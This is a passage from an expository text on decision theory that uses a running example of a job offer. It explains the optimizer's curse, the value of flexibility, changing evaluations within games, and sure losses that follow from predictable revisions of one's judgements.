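This answers Savage's worry about paradox, since a theorist can consistently assume that a limited reasoner makes the best choice she can see about how much to think. But it doesn't help Dana decide when to go to bed, because the proof doesn't show how to construct the list, and it takes her impressions as given, though they may be badly wrong. Also, no procedure on the list can resolve the uncertainty about that procedure.

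Russell and Subramanian observe that finding the best way to deliberate about a decision is often harder than making the decision. They suggest a more practical approach, which is to look for a program that does well across all the situations it will face, given the machine it runs on. Dana could similarly work out a habit once, such as sleeping on any decision that involves moving house, and use it for years. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) similarly finds that perfect reasoning about its own reasoning may take so much computing that a good reasoner does worse than with none, while a modest amount can work better than either.

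### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

When Dana stops thinking, she will presumably choose the option with the highest figure. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that someone who does this should expect disappointment, even if her estimate of each option is right on average. This is because choosing the highest estimate favours options that have been overestimated. In their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The effect weakens as the true values move further apart, and this pattern remained after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the paper's simulations.

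A smaller example shows the problem and its solution. Two jobs are each equally likely to be worth 40 or 60, independently of each other. Dana's rating of a job is its value plus an error that is equally likely to be 10 or −10.

| Her rating | How often she gives it | What the job is worth on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1/4 | 40 |
| 50 | 1/2 | 50 |
| 70 | 1/4 | 60 |

If she picks the job with the higher rating, that rating averages 57.5, but the job is worth only 53.75 on average. She can correct for this by replacing each rating with the figure in the last column, which is closer to the overall average of 50. The higher of the two corrected ratings averages 53.75, the same as the average worth of the job she picks.

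The curse doesn't affect the corrected ratings because they are rational forecasts. A rational forecast already takes into account everything she knows, including her ratings of the alternatives, so jobs with a forecast of 60 are worth 60 on average. She therefore learns nothing new about a job when she picks it for having the highest forecast.

In the example, the correction changes what she expects but not what she chooses, because both ratings are equally reliable. When they aren't, it can reverse the choice. Suppose lives like the ones Dana is considering are worth 50 on average, with a variance of 100. She knows her present life well, so her 55 for staying put contains an error with a variance of only 10. She is guessing about the new city, so her 58 has an error variance of 100. The standard correction keeps 100/(100 + 10) of the first figure's distance from 50, and half of the second's:

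Staying put: 50 + 5 × 100/110 ≈ 54.5

Accepting: 50 + 8 × 100/200 = 54

The correction removes the job's lead, but it is only as reliable as the 50 and the variances, and Dana has few comparable decisions from which to estimate them. An analyst comparing many options at once can estimate them from the options themselves. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, this method, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, is used in both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one that the statistician published a year later.

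### Keeping both options open

Savage conceded that a prize is really an opportunity to choose. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies how people rank such opportunities, which he represents as sets of options to choose from later. If a person's tastes are settled, a set is worth only as much as its best option. Kreps allows a person to prefer a set to each of the smaller sets that make it up. He shows that someone with such preferences acts as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

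Dana might ask the firm for a week to think. If she accepts the job tonight, she gets 58, and if she turns it down, she gets 55. If a week of thought is equally likely to move her evaluation of the job to 68 or 48, she would accept at 68 and decline at 48, which gets her 61.5 on average. She should give up at most 3.5 points for the week, which is also what the thinking is worth, because keeping the choice open helps her only if she might change her mind.

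Flexibility is worth less when the evaluations of the options rise and fall together. Suppose a good week would raise Dana's evaluation of the job to 68 and of staying put to 65, and a bad week would lower them to 48 and 45. She would accept the job in either case, so the week would be worth nothing to her, even though both evaluations would change by 10.

She can want the week without knowing what she might think of during it. Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* extends the model so that we can infer from a person's rankings which future preferences she is allowing for. The extended model also allows her to sometimes prefer limiting her own options.

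Whether she should do so depends on the viewpoint from which she will choose later. Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, proposes that a person should judge in advance whether each of her possible later viewpoints is superior to her present one, inferior to it, or neither. Learning something leads to a superior viewpoint and forgetting leads to an inferior one. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to give him an inferior one. Suppose Dana knows that by midnight gloom will make her rate the job 10 points lower for no good reason. If she decides then, she will turn it down and get 55 instead of 58, so she would do better to accept at ten or put the letter away until morning.

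### Agreements that look worse after more thought

Dana's second thoughts also affect the firm. The usual models of games assign each player a fixed utility for every way the game can end. Beckmann's *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation* (2005) requires an outcome to include everything that matters to the agent, as Schwarz does. Under these assumptions, a player can't notice halfway through that an ending is worse than she thought.

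*Procedurally Justifiable Strategies* (Kemper and Wichardt, 2021) introduces context games, in which a player's evaluation of an ending can change during the game. The player's utility for an ending combines a monetary payoff, which is fixed and known to everyone, with a psychological payoff, such as shame or pride, which depends on the point in the game from which the player evaluates the ending.

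In the main example, Anne is deciding whether to take her son shopping. At home, she rates taking him and refusing to buy sweets at 4, leaving him behind at 3, and taking him and giving in at 2. At the till, with people watching him make a scene, she rates refusing at only 1 and giving in still at 2. She gives in, and ends up with the outcome she ranked last at home.

A player may partly foresee such a change. For a change one move away, Kemper and Wichardt set her predicted value at d times the later value plus (1 − d) times the present one, where d runs from 0 for no foresight to 1 for perfect foresight. At home, Anne therefore predicts that refusing will be worth 4 − 3d at the till. If d is below 2/3, this is above 2, so she expects to refuse and takes her son. With more foresight, she leaves him at home. But more foresight doesn't always help. In a longer example, a player with no foresight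 ends up with an outcome she initially preferred to the one she would have reached with perfect foresight.

Further thought can change a player's perceived payoffs in the same way that a new setting can. Suppose that on Monday the firm can offer Dana its standard contract or one that lets her work from home and stay in her county. If she agrees, the firm spends the week preparing for her, and she signs or withdraws on Friday. During the week she remembers her nephew.

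| How it ends | Value to the firm | Value to Dana on Monday | Value to Dana on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| She signs the standard contract | 10 | 58 | 50 |
| She signs the home-working contract | 6 | 60 | 57 |
| She agrees and then withdraws | −2 | 55 | 55 |

On Monday's figures Dana would sign either contract, so the firm offers the standard one. She agrees in good faith, but on Friday she withdraws because she now values withdrawing at 55 and the standard contract at 50. If both sides had foreseen this, the firm would have offered home working, she would have signed, and both would have been better off.

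She could still ask for home working on Friday. But a recruit who has had no second thoughts would also like to ask, since she prefers 60 to 58, and the firm can't tell which kind of recruit Dana is. If it thinks that four in five such requests are bluffs, and that bluffers will sign anyway, refusing is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6 to the firm, more than the 6 it gets by agreeing. It refuses, and Dana leaves. She would have done better to ask for time before she agreed to anything.

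### When changing evaluations guarantee a loss

Someone who trades on her evaluations can lose money when they change. Suppose Dana again buys and sells contracts on the job's eventual value at her current figure. If she buys one at six o'clock for £70 and sells it at ten for £58, she loses £12. But she was not certain to lose. If her figure had been equally likely to rise to £82, the trader on the other side would have been just as likely to lose £12.

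Nobody can arrange a sure loss for Dana as long as she has coherent probabilities for her later figures and can't foresee the direction of her revisions. Her trades are fair by her own probabilities, so her expected loss over any limited series of them is zero, which rules out a sure loss.

Predictable revisions remove this protection. If thinking for an evening always lowers her figure by 5 points, a trader can sell her the contract at six o'clock, buy it back at ten, and keep £5 however the job turns out. He can also exploit a figure that moves back and forth. In the model where Dana alternately imagines the work and her distance from her family, her rating of the job eventually alternates between about 67 and 53. If staying put is worth 60, she will give up as much as 7 points to swap it for the job after imagining the work, and as much as 7 to swap back after imagining her family. Someone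 who takes 5 points for each swap gains 10 every round, and she ends each round with the option she started with.

Dana takes these losses only if she acts on her latest figure each time and ignores the pattern. Once she notices it, she can correct her first figure by the usual 5 points, or refuse to swap until she has thought about both sides. Anne loses even with no trader involved, because she doesn't notice the pattern in her own reactions at the till. A parent who notices it avoids the loss, even though her evaluations change just as much.

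If Dana loses money because of an effect she has never thought of, however, the loss doesn't show that she was irrational. A friend who knows the council's rule about her nephew could sell her the contract for £58, remind her of the rule, and buy it back for £50. Like Hacking's bookmaker, he would profit because he knows more than she does. She can protect herself by quoting two prices, say £50 to buy and £66 to sell. Nobody can then profit from revisions of up to 8 points, but she also turns down some trades that would have been good for her.

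If customers' first evaluations of a holiday flat are usually too high, a salesman can profit by insisting that they sign today, before they have thought about the maintenance fees. A cooling-off period, in which buyers may cancel, lets them act on their later evaluation instead.
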